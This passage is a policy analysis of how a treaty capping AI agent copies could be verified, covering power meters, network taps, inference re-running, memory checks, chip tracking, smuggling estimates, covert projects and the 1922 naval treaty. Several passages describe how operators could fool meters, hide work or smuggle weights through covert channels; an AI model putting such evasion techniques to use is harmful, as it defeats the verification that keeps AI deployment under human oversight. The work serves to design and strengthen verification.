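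Slower growth in chips would keep that time from shrinking. Under Gan's formula for equal rivals, an agreement that could hold until month 12.4 if computing doubled every six months could hold until about month 22 if it doubled every 12. Davidson tentatively favours going further by first banning new chips and chip factories while software improves slowly. Governments could build more data centres later if this proved too strict, but changing course from Plan A would mean destroying valuable ones. He admits that software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware, and that relying on larger computers would probably be safer because people could more easily read the models' reasoning.

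Licences that expire could cut short a violator's first jump in copies, though they would not slow it. Suppose chips stop working unless the other members renew their licences every three months. If research speed rises with the square root of the number of copies, a violator that ran ten times as many copies would gain a lead of at most six and a half months before its chips stopped. With weekly renewals, the lead would be about two weeks. This works only if the others notice the violation before the next renewal and the violator can't disable the shutdown mechanism. Davidson warns that a violator could secretly do so in advance, and would then lose nothing when the licences ran out.

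Members could also put the chips where no single country controls them. The Iran deal did something similar with the centrifuges Iran had taken out of service, which stayed in the country in storage monitored by international inspectors. Iran could have reinstalled them, but not quickly or without anyone noticing. Inspectors at a data centre could hold one of two keys needed to run more copies. The breakout time would then include the time needed to seize the building and get around the inspectors' key.

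Plan A's foreign sites would make seizure harder, since a violator would first have to send troops abroad. Davidson thinks a violator might do that, and suggests keeping each country's military away from its own data centres. thezvi quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there, but thezvi doesn't consider this an especially hard part of the plan if the economics work out. Joint custody is more complicated if a third power can break out. If some of Europe's data centres were within America's reach and others within China's, the United States couldn't stop a European breakout without China's help, and China might prefer to join in.

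## Can inspectors tell how many copies declared hardware is running?

Other states can use their response window only if somebody notices the violation. The easiest place to look is declared hardware, the AI chips whose locations owners have reported to the inspecting body. Inspectors can visit and count these chips, but they can't tell by looking how many copies the chips are running.

### What a power meter can show

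Inspectors can use a data centre's size and power supply to estimate how much work its chips could do, but not how many copies the chips are running. The same chips could be running many slow copies or a tenth as many fast ones, or they could be training a model.

Inspectors can't even tell from a power meter how much work the chips did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computing an operator could hide from a perfect meter. The energy an operation takes depends on the numbers being multiplied, their precision and the chip's voltage. Inspectors have to allow for an honest operator that does its declared work in a way that uses a lot of energy. A dishonest operator can do the same work with less energy and use the rest for hidden work.

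On Nvidia's A100 chips, the meter alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at full speed. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. This is a worst case that real hardware may not reach, but a schedule designed to fool the meter still hid at least 41%. When Kimpson and colleagues let inspectors re-run the declared work and put the tightest restrictions on the operator, the amount of hidden work that couldn't be ruled out fell to 5.9%. Under a copy limit that lets agents use only 10% of an owner's chips, hiding another 5.9% would still allow 59% more copies.

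Meters are better at recognising what kind of work a chip does than at counting copies. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) trained a monitor on the electric current of chips that were idle or doing inference. The monitor then flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chips were training, even when the researchers tried to disguise the training in five ways. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the regular rhythm of training steps in the simulated power use of a whole data centre. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These methods suit a ban on training but would do little to enforce a copy limit, because extra copies do inference just as the permitted ones do, and copies working on separate tasks have no common rhythm.

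### Accounting for the work

Inspectors therefore have to find out what the chips did and infer the number of copies from that. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the job into four questions: whether the declared models produced the declared outputs, whether those models and outputs follow the rules, whether the declared work accounts for everything the known data centres did, and whether anyone has hidden data centres.

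Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to answer these questions: security features inside the chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. A violator would have to get past all of them. Baker and colleagues wrote about rules for models, data and code, so their scheme would need an extra step to estimate the number of copies from the amount of computing work.

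*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya at MIRI, gives the most detailed design for the technical part. The system is meant for two rival states with the best hackers in the world. It starts with network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Inspectors would divide a data centre into pods of perhaps a few hundred chips and tap every connection between a pod and the outside. A pod that size can run a large model by itself, so the heaviest traffic stays inside and the taps mostly have to handle requests, answers and files.

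The taps send the inspectors hashes of this traffic rather than the traffic itself. Hashes are short fingerprints that change if anybody alters the data but don't reveal what the data are. The operator keeps the data and writes a manifest, a list describing what each stretch of traffic was. Because the inspectors already have the hashes, the operator can't rewrite its records later.

Inspectors then pick hashes at random, and the operator has to bring the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre. An operator that can't do this fails the check. The room contains at least three sets of computers, including one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each set re-runs the recorded work with the declared model and compares the result with the recorded output. If all the sets agree, the computers send a short verdict out of the room.

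Finally, inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula meant for audits of cloud companies:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches, and it's the hardest term to check. The company in the earlier example could run 2 million slow copies, but the treaty allowed it 200,000. Suppose its records account for 85% of what its chips could have done, and it says the rest was idle. If that isn't true, the other 15% could have run another 300,000 copies, which is more than the treaty allows in total. Baker and colleagues list estimating utilisation among the problems researchers still have to solve.

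An earlier MIRI overview, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), describes similar accounting for limits on training and calls the task difficult, partly because both sides would have to trust the computers that re-run the work. Cankaya avoids this problem by giving each side its own computers and releasing a verdict only if the results match.

### Three hundred random checks

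Inspectors can't re-run everything, but they don't need to. If a share *p* of the work breaks the rules and inspectors check *n* random samples, the chance that they catch at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of the work is undeclared and inspectors check 300 samples, the chance of finding any of it is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This chance doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If a larger share of the work is undeclared, inspectors need far fewer checks to find some of it.

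| Share of the work that breaks the rules | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an actor secretly doubled its copies, half of its agents' work would be illegal, so five checks would probably expose it. This helps a copy limit, because a violator needs many extra copies to gain a decisive advantage. With Gan's payoffs, a 32% chance of timely detection was enough to deter a violation, and even the case with a much larger prize required only 83%. Inspectors would also have to check the work within the response window, but Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of pieces of work a day.

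The calculation holds only if the samples are drawn from all the work and every check of a bad sample exposes it. If half of the undeclared 1% never appears in the records, the chance of catching it with 300 checks drops from 95% to about 78%. If none of it appears there, no number of checks will find it.

Taps help because inspectors sample the traffic itself, so leaving a job off the operator's list isn't enough to hide it. But a hidden copy might send nothing out of its pod for weeks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for such a tap. It states that the tap doesn't directly prevent hidden work and only makes it harder to get the results out.

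Hidden copies may not need to send out much data. An operator could conceal their results in ordinary-looking answers or send them by some other physical route. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) tests a defence against thieves who hide a model's weights in its answers. For one 30-billion-weight model, the checks cut the hidden information to less than 0.5% of the traffic. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. It estimates that a thief who could have taken a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days with the checks in place.

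That defends well against theft of a model but does little to stop hidden copies from communicating. One terabyte in 200 days is five gigabytes a day, enough for hundreds of millions of words. Cankaya thinks it's realistic to keep other hidden channels below kilobits per second. A channel of one kilobit per second would take about 250 years to leak the same model, but it could carry nearly two million words a day. A description of a newly discovered software flaw might need only a few hundred words. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the taps alone and must also show that the chips had no spare capacity for hidden work.

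### Re-running work that varies between runs

Re-running works only if inspectors can tell cheating from harmless variation. Computers round off numbers, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different results, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many tasks share a batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with its random choices switched off and produced 80 different texts.

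Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by having the operator and the inspector use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. More than 98% of the tokens then match exactly. For those that don't, the inspector measures how strongly the trusted model preferred a different token. Small differences probably come from rounding, but many large ones suggest the operator ran something else. The inspector can feed the whole finished text into the model at once, which is about three to five times as fast as generating it.

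The experiments covered three open models, with about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups. Some set-ups were honest but used different chips or software, and others secretly changed the model or its settings. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 300 tokens were enough to detect a model compressed to four bits per weight almost every time. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With the largest model, the standard test couldn't reliably detect the two smallest changes when honest set-ups used different kinds of chip.

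A compressed model takes up less memory, so an operator that declared the full model but secretly ran a compressed one would have room for more copies on the same hardware.

False alarms add up over the life of a treaty. If inspectors ran one test a day with a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest operator would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however long inspectors use it. On four models, the test quickly detected operators that ignored the agreed seed. But within 250 responses, it didn't always detect operators that used the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit of data per token.

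Exact matches would mostly remove this problem. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that ordinary inference software gives bit-for-bit identical results when run with the same type of chip, software, number format, batch size and way of splitting the model between chips. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so inspectors wouldn't need the same chips as the operator.

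Inspectors can use rounding in the chips' results to estimate the batch size, which is the number of tasks the chips process together. This shows roughly how many copies were active at that moment. If an operator reported 20 tasks in a batch that held 40, inspectors could often detect the false report from the rounding. However, neighbouring batch sizes sometimes produce identical results, and so do many batch sizes when the chips read long prompts. The batch also leaves out copies that are waiting, for example for a website to load.

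An exact mismatch still wouldn't prove cheating, since a software bug or a cosmic ray can also cause one. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, but they won't deter anyone by accepting every excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of further disclosures that would settle whether a mismatch came from a fault or from cheating.

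### Memory checks, meters and registers

Memory checks could show whether supposedly idle chips are really idle. Inspectors fill a machine's memory with random data and ask for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, it still holds the data and has no room for a model. The time limit matters because the operator might have moved the data elsewhere. A machine can read its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds.

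In the example above, inspectors could run surprise memory checks on the 15% of capacity that the company says was idle. Filling the fast memory of a whole pod would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. The operator could restart hidden copies after the check, so inspectors would have to return at unpredictable times. Cankaya says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

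With metering, chips would record their own work. This could give the most detailed account, and Petrie and colleagues propose processors that issue verifiable receipts for what data a chip processed and how. Ordinary chips already have counters, but the operator controls them and could falsify the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tries to get around this by setting chips small tasks and timing the responses, which change when a chip is busy. That can show that a chip is in use, but not how many copies are using it.

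Companies that charge by the token also have a commercial reason to misreport their counts, as *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) points out. A provider can commit to its records with hashes so that it can't change them afterwards, but the original entries may still be false.

A register of agent identities would count copies directly. Each copy would get a number linked to its owner when it starts, and give it up when it stops. Banks, websites and other companies could refuse to deal with agents that have no number, which would expose unregistered copies that need to deal with outsiders. The register would do little to expose copies that do research inside their owner's data centre, where nobody asks for a number. An owner could also make several copies share a number. The register is therefore most useful as a declaration that inspectors can check against other evidence.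 If it lists 200,000 copies and the audited traffic contains twice as much work as they could do, inspectors can ask the owner to explain the difference.

### Which parts exist

| Part | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Network taps | Stock exchanges and security agencies use ordinary taps. The version for rival states still needs engineering and testing |
| Re-running inference | Working research software, tested on open models |
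| Sealed audit rooms | A design, with simpler precedents in nuclear inspections |
| Memory checks | Early experiments |
| Power meters | Tests on single chips and simulations of data centres |
| Tamper-proof metering | Proposals |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Ready to start with little preparation |

Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Cankaya's design goal is equipment that inspectors could install within weeks or months, which is not an estimate of how long the remaining research will take. The closest to a forecast is Scher and colleagues' hope that engineers could retrofit existing chips within one or two years.

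Until then, inspectors would have to rely heavily on insiders. That may work for a secret project with a large staff, but a company needs very few people to start extra copies of a model it already runs. For this reason, Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably expose small deployments.

### Who pays, and who gets to see the data?

Ordinary users would probably pay for the checks through higher prices or slower service. Cankaya replies that the equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Re-running can take little computing power because the number of samples doesn't grow with the data centre. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a calculation correct without revealing the data, take far more, but might still be practical for random checks. In his example, a company with 200,000 chips uses 100 of them to produce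 about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeds, inspectors can be 95% sure that less than 0.028% of the work broke the rules, though again only if the samples are drawn from all of it. The example uses a fairly small model, and one a hundred times as large might need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs.

These figures leave out the guards, the sealed rooms and the storage. The storage also creates a privacy problem, because operators would have to keep conversations they might otherwise delete, or at least be able to reproduce them. That would make it hard for a provider to promise customers that it keeps no record, a promise Plan A would let some providers make.

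A copy limit would need a lower threshold for inspection than a rule about training, so more people would have to accept inspections. Baker and colleagues consider only operations that use thousands of chips for several months, which exempts small businesses and people with home computers. But 2,000 chips could run 40,000 slow copies, and a cyberattack might take less than a month.

Governments and companies will worry more that an inspector's device in a data centre might be used to steal a model, customer data or military plans. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His design therefore uses simple optical parts to control where the data go. A splitter made of fused glass fibres gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors' devices send,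 so the operator can check that it contains only the agreed hashes and verdicts. Earlier systems set a precedent by measuring the radiation from nuclear warheads in a way that showed inspectors only whether a warhead had passed.

This answers the worry about taps well, because they handle simple data in a fixed way. The sealed room is harder to protect, because its computers work on the model and users' conversations, and even a few leaked bits could matter. A rigged device could leak one bit through each deliberate fault, so the two sides would have to limit how many faults they tolerate. If every data centre had its own room, there would also be many rooms to guard.

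Armed forces may refuse inspections. Exempting military systems might make a treaty easier to sign, but a government could then move its extra copies to military data centres. If a treaty let agents use 10% of a country's chips and exempted another 5%, the country could run 50% more copies than the limit was meant to allow. Treaty members could instead count the chips at each exempt site, assume that all of them run copies, and count the 5% against the country's quota. Inspectors would not see what the chips were running, but the government would still have to reveal each site's location and number of chips.

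## Could a firm or state hide the hardware?

Inspections at declared sites miss chips hidden elsewhere. An operator that expects inspectors to catch extra copies in a known data centre may run them at another site, on chips it kept off the register or smuggled in later.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that their owners have hidden. They reviewed eight proposals and found that most of the attention goes to monitored chips. But they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. They wrote about limits on AI development, but a copy limit would depend on the same three jobs.

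### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm it reaches a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, because governments could halt production at any factory inspectors can't track, and nobody could yet build a secret factory for such chips.

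Chinese factories would have to take part too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing capacity, but even a fraction of Huawei's output could supply a large hidden fleet.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in. They would check that a random sample of the registered chips was there and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

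Chips that report their own location would take longer. A chip could answer signals from servers around the world. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. But a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine answer in its place. The MIRI report estimates that chips that can resist this are at least two years away. The tamper-proof casings described earlier could protect the key in existing chips, but producing and fitting them would take about a year once engineers had developed them.

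### Finding the chips already sold

Most existing chips would probably come under monitoring because their owners declared them. Epoch AI estimates that five companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, and these companies would find it hard to deny having AI chips.

Sales records cover much of the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents) to the company that owns them. They expect further work to trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house about 15% of the total, though it had looked only for large buildings.

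The records also contain mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its figure for other owners, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. An inspector who finds a gap of that size has to work out whether it comes from hidden chips or an accounting error.

Satellites can help find large sites, mainly by the sites' cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the signs fade as a site gets smaller.

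| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | What an observer sees outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

In one analysis, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this analysis alone, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Their threshold is also based on the assumption that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. They can't rule out that owners who do try could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

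Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts shows up in a power company's data, but it could also come from a bitcoin mine, a paper mill or a university campus. An owner could avoid the records by generating its own power. The AI Futures Project, for example, imagines a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam. Sensors on the ground might pick up vibrations from an underground site's cooling equipment, but someone would have to suspect the site first.

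A copy limit makes hiding hardware easier in one respect, because scattered chips can still run copies. A violator could spread 500,000 chips over 500 sites of 1,000 chips each, all too small for satellites to detect reliably. But a copy limit can tolerate more undetected small clusters than a ban on AI research can. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the new methods behind two leading models. At the rate in the earlier example, eight chips would run only 160 slow copies, too few to affect the balance of power.

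### People who talk

Scher calls secret data centres the hardest problem in enforcing a research ban and thinks whistleblowers and spies are the best way to find them. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work are among the few of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue that governments could set up easily, unlike methods for checking what chips are doing.

The SEC, an American financial regulator, offers a model for paying whistleblowers. It gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests adding asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Intelligence agencies could also watch for unusual hiring or for payments to rent AI chips.

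A hidden data centre needs builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom might reveal it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. Splitting the chips among many sites hides them better from satellites but usually means more people know about them. A violator could reduce the risk of being reported by telling the workers they were building an ordinary data centre.

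Spying also works without the other side's permission. The American think tank IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing on their own. Arms treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 protected this kind of monitoring by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's, and a copy limit could include the same rule.

### What smugglers have already moved

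Smugglers have shown that large numbers of AI chips can get around export controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. That much hardware could run about 13 million slow copies at the rate in the earlier example.

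Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It first added up indictments and press reports about chips that had left legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central guess was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales and gave 700,000. The two estimates roughly agree, but both depend heavily on guesses about what reporters and prosecutors missed.

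Two cases make up most of the known total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a company that was sending them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. Nvidia told the Financial Times it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

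The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though it considered anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible. It also describes a single order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. Epoch AI notes that this order was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's own staff, but still counts the chips as smuggled.

Trade statistics can reveal smuggling even when no informant reports it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

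Private smugglers might move fewer chips than these flows suggest if China had joined a copy limit. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them openly, and reporters can count the dealers. If the Chinese government wanted the limit to work, it could shut this market down. But if the government itself wanted to hide chips, it could take over chips already in the country before inspectors arrived.

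### How large could a covert project be?

The AI Futures Project has estimated that a covert project, meaning a secret effort on undeclared hardware, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% interval) before Plan A began, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that a competent Chinese operation starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief summary of the plan, says that inspectors would track 98.5% of chips, which leaves 1.5%, close to the top of that range.

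In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The story's covert-project branch assumes about 500,000. In a discussion of the plan, a reader cited a median of 1.5 million, and the AI Futures Project replied that this figure didn't account for the chance that someone discovers the covert project.

The AI Futures Project combined its estimate of hidden chips with a model of AI progress to judge how dangerous a covert project would be. In the model, a project with so few chips takes more than ten years to develop superintelligence, even though it can use algorithms that others publish. The team expects better lie detectors and inspection technology to have exposed any such project by 2040. The team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

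These ten years do little to protect a copy limit, because a covert project to run more copies of an existing model doesn't need to develop anything. At 20 slow copies per chip, 500,000 hidden chips could run 10 million copies as soon as someone loaded the model.

### Why a tighter limit makes hidden chips more valuable

Whether 10 million hidden copies matter depends on how many copies run legally. The 500,000 hidden chips are only 0.25% of the world's 200 million. But if the limit allows agents on just 1% of chips, the hidden chips would equal a quarter of those that legally run agents.

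| Share of the world's chips that may run agents | Chips running agents legally | Hidden chips as a share of these |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 million | 0.25% |
| 10% | 20 million | 2.5% |
| 1% | 2 million | 25% |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 250% |

Hidden chips give an even larger advantage over a single rival. If two states split the 1% limit equally, each may run agents on a million chips. A state with another 500,000 hidden chips can run 50% more copies than its rival, and by the square-root rule its research is about 22% faster. With a limit of 0.1%, each state would have 100,000 legal chips, and the same 500,000 hidden chips would give the violator six times as many copies and make its research about 2.4 times as fast.

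Inspectors have to find more of the hidden chips as the limit gets tighter. To keep hidden chips below 5% of those that legally run agents, inspectors could miss 1 million chips under a 10% limit but only 10,000 under a 0.1% limit. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 chips is about the smallest that satellites reliably find, even if nobody is hiding it.

If the other states discover the hidden fleet in time, they can use the compute overhang to respond. Under a 1% limit, they could start running agents on some of the 198 million declared chips not already used for that, and the hidden copies would soon be a tiny minority. They would not have this reserve if they had destroyed their spare chips. The overhang therefore makes a secret fleet less attractive, but it also makes an open breach faster.

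### Would dismantling the industry make small projects more dangerous?

This tradeoff came up in a debate about Plan A. A critic asked why governments with enough political will for the plan wouldn't dismantle the chip industry instead. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good or better, but could make covert projects more of a threat. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage, because everyone else would have far more. If the rest of the world had given up advanced chips, a project of that size might spend a decade improving its algorithms and come within a few years of automating AI research, and no rival would be able to catch up.

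The critic was less worried. If the great powers feared AI enough to destroy their own chip factories, neither would want to start a covert project. If one did, spies would be more than 70% likely to find it, and the others would probably bomb it. The hidden chips might also wear out after about five years. Even a project with the best AI would have few computers and robots to use it with. Under Plan A, by contrast, such a project could try to seize a few percent of the world's enormous data centres and connect its AI to an economy full of robots.

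Another participant doubted that fear would be enough, because frightened states would agree on a lower limit but each could still gain power by slightly exceeding it in secret.

The critic's 70% is a guess, and it may be too low to deter a violation. In the earlier inspection game, suppose a successful breakout is worth 10, compliance is worth 2.5, and a state whose project is bombed gets 0. Deterrence then requires a 75% chance of timely detection. The point about chips wearing out is also weaker for a copy limit, because a violator that already has a capable model might need its hidden chips for only a few months. The lack of robots and factories would still limit its economic growth, but wouldn't hinder a cyberattack.

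### Inspections on suspicion

If a satellite image or an informant points to a hidden site, inspectors have to get inside. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at short notice, and that state has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever demanded one.

Accusing another state can be risky. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and it loses credibility if the inspectors find nothing. It may also hesitate if the suspected violator has a powerful patron that could retaliate. A right to inspect that depends on someone being willing to make an accusation may therefore offer little protection against the states that matter most.

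A treaty could avoid this problem by making some inspections automatic. For example, inspectors would have to visit if a country couldn't account for 1,000 registered chips, or if a building drew 10 megawatts without a known reason. No government would have to accuse another, so a patron would have no accuser to punish. But a violator that knew the triggers could keep each site just below them.

Lower triggers would catch smaller sites but also cause far more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to visit. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use that much power. A violator could also drive away a container with 100 chips before inspectors arrived, while a site with 10,000 chips would be much harder to empty.

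Scher also suggests international search warrants. A judge appointed with the host country's consent would decide whether the evidence justified a search. This could protect states from harassment, but every hearing would take up some of the time available to respond and might warn the suspect.

### When a home computer can run an agent

All of this assumes that capable agents need specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse consumer hardware, but they expect more efficient algorithms to reduce the computing that a violation requires. A model with 70 billion weights takes up only 35 gigabytes if its weights are compressed to four bits each, and some expensive home computers already have enough memory to run it, though slowly.

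Home computers are a bigger threat to a limit on copying than to a ban on training. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful training run spread over separate locations had reached only about 0.1% of the size of a leading model's, and even that run used AI chips. But if 10 million home computers could each run one capable agent, together they would run as many as the 500,000 hidden chips in the scenario. A government could hardly borrow that many computers in secret, but it could buy them openly as office equipment, and no chip register would list them.

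Inspectors would then have to control the model files instead of the chips. Scher lists this as one way to enforce a research ban, but thinks AI companies' security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model. If a developer has already published a capable model, nobody can recall it. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, the plan assumes it will take about ten years for computing that inspectors can't track to become a practical alternative.

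A loose limit could survive this change for longer than a strict one. If agents could legally run on 10% of the scenario's 200 million chips, there would be about 400 million legal copies, and another 10 million on home computers would add 2.5%. If the limit were 0.1%, there would be 4 million legal copies, and home computers could run 2.5 times as many.

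## What happened when the great powers capped their battleships?

Nobody has tried a copy limit yet, but in 1922 five rival powers put a numerical cap on battleships, the strongest weapon of their day. The cap held for more than a decade, even though the powers sent no inspectors to one another's shipyards.

### Scrapping ships by name

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning or building larger battleships, although money was short. In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by listing ships that the United States and other countries should scrap. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), he offered to give up 30 American ships totalling 846,000 tons, half of them still under construction, if Britain gave up 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000. The United States eventually gave up 771,000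 tons.

The three powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy in February 1922. It capped each navy's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (which were faster but usually had thinner armour). The treaty text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives these totals:

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American total | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
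|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches in calibre. The tonnage totals therefore allowed the United States and Britain 15 ships of the largest size each, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each. With a few exceptions, the powers also agreed not to start building any capital ships for ten years. After that, they could replace a ship once it was 20 years old.

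The treaty gave navies six months from its entry into force to make surplus ships unfit for combat by removing the guns, ammunition, radios and other equipment, and 18 months to sink the ships, break them up or turn them into targets. Navies couldn't store their extra battleships and bring them back when the treaty failed, so the treaty left little that resembled a compute overhang.

Japan's wish to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that schoolchildren had helped pay for, nearly upset the balance. Naval Gazing (2018) recounts that Japan kept it in exchange for scrapping more old ships. The Americans then completed two similar ships, and the British got permission to build two new ones. The exception for Japan thus led to four more battleships in other navies.

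### Why Japan accepted a smaller fleet

Japanese naval planners thought an attacking fleet needed to be about 50% stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70% of America's tonnage, the American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's, just under that threshold. With 60%, the American fleet would be 67% larger. Japan therefore seemed able to defend itself at 70% but not at 60%, and many of its officers thought 60% was unacceptable.

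The head of the Japanese delegation, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, disagreed. He saw that mutual limits could work in Japan's favour because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. In an open race, American industry could have outbuilt Japan by far more than five to three. Without Katō's knowledge, American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so the American negotiators knew the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept.

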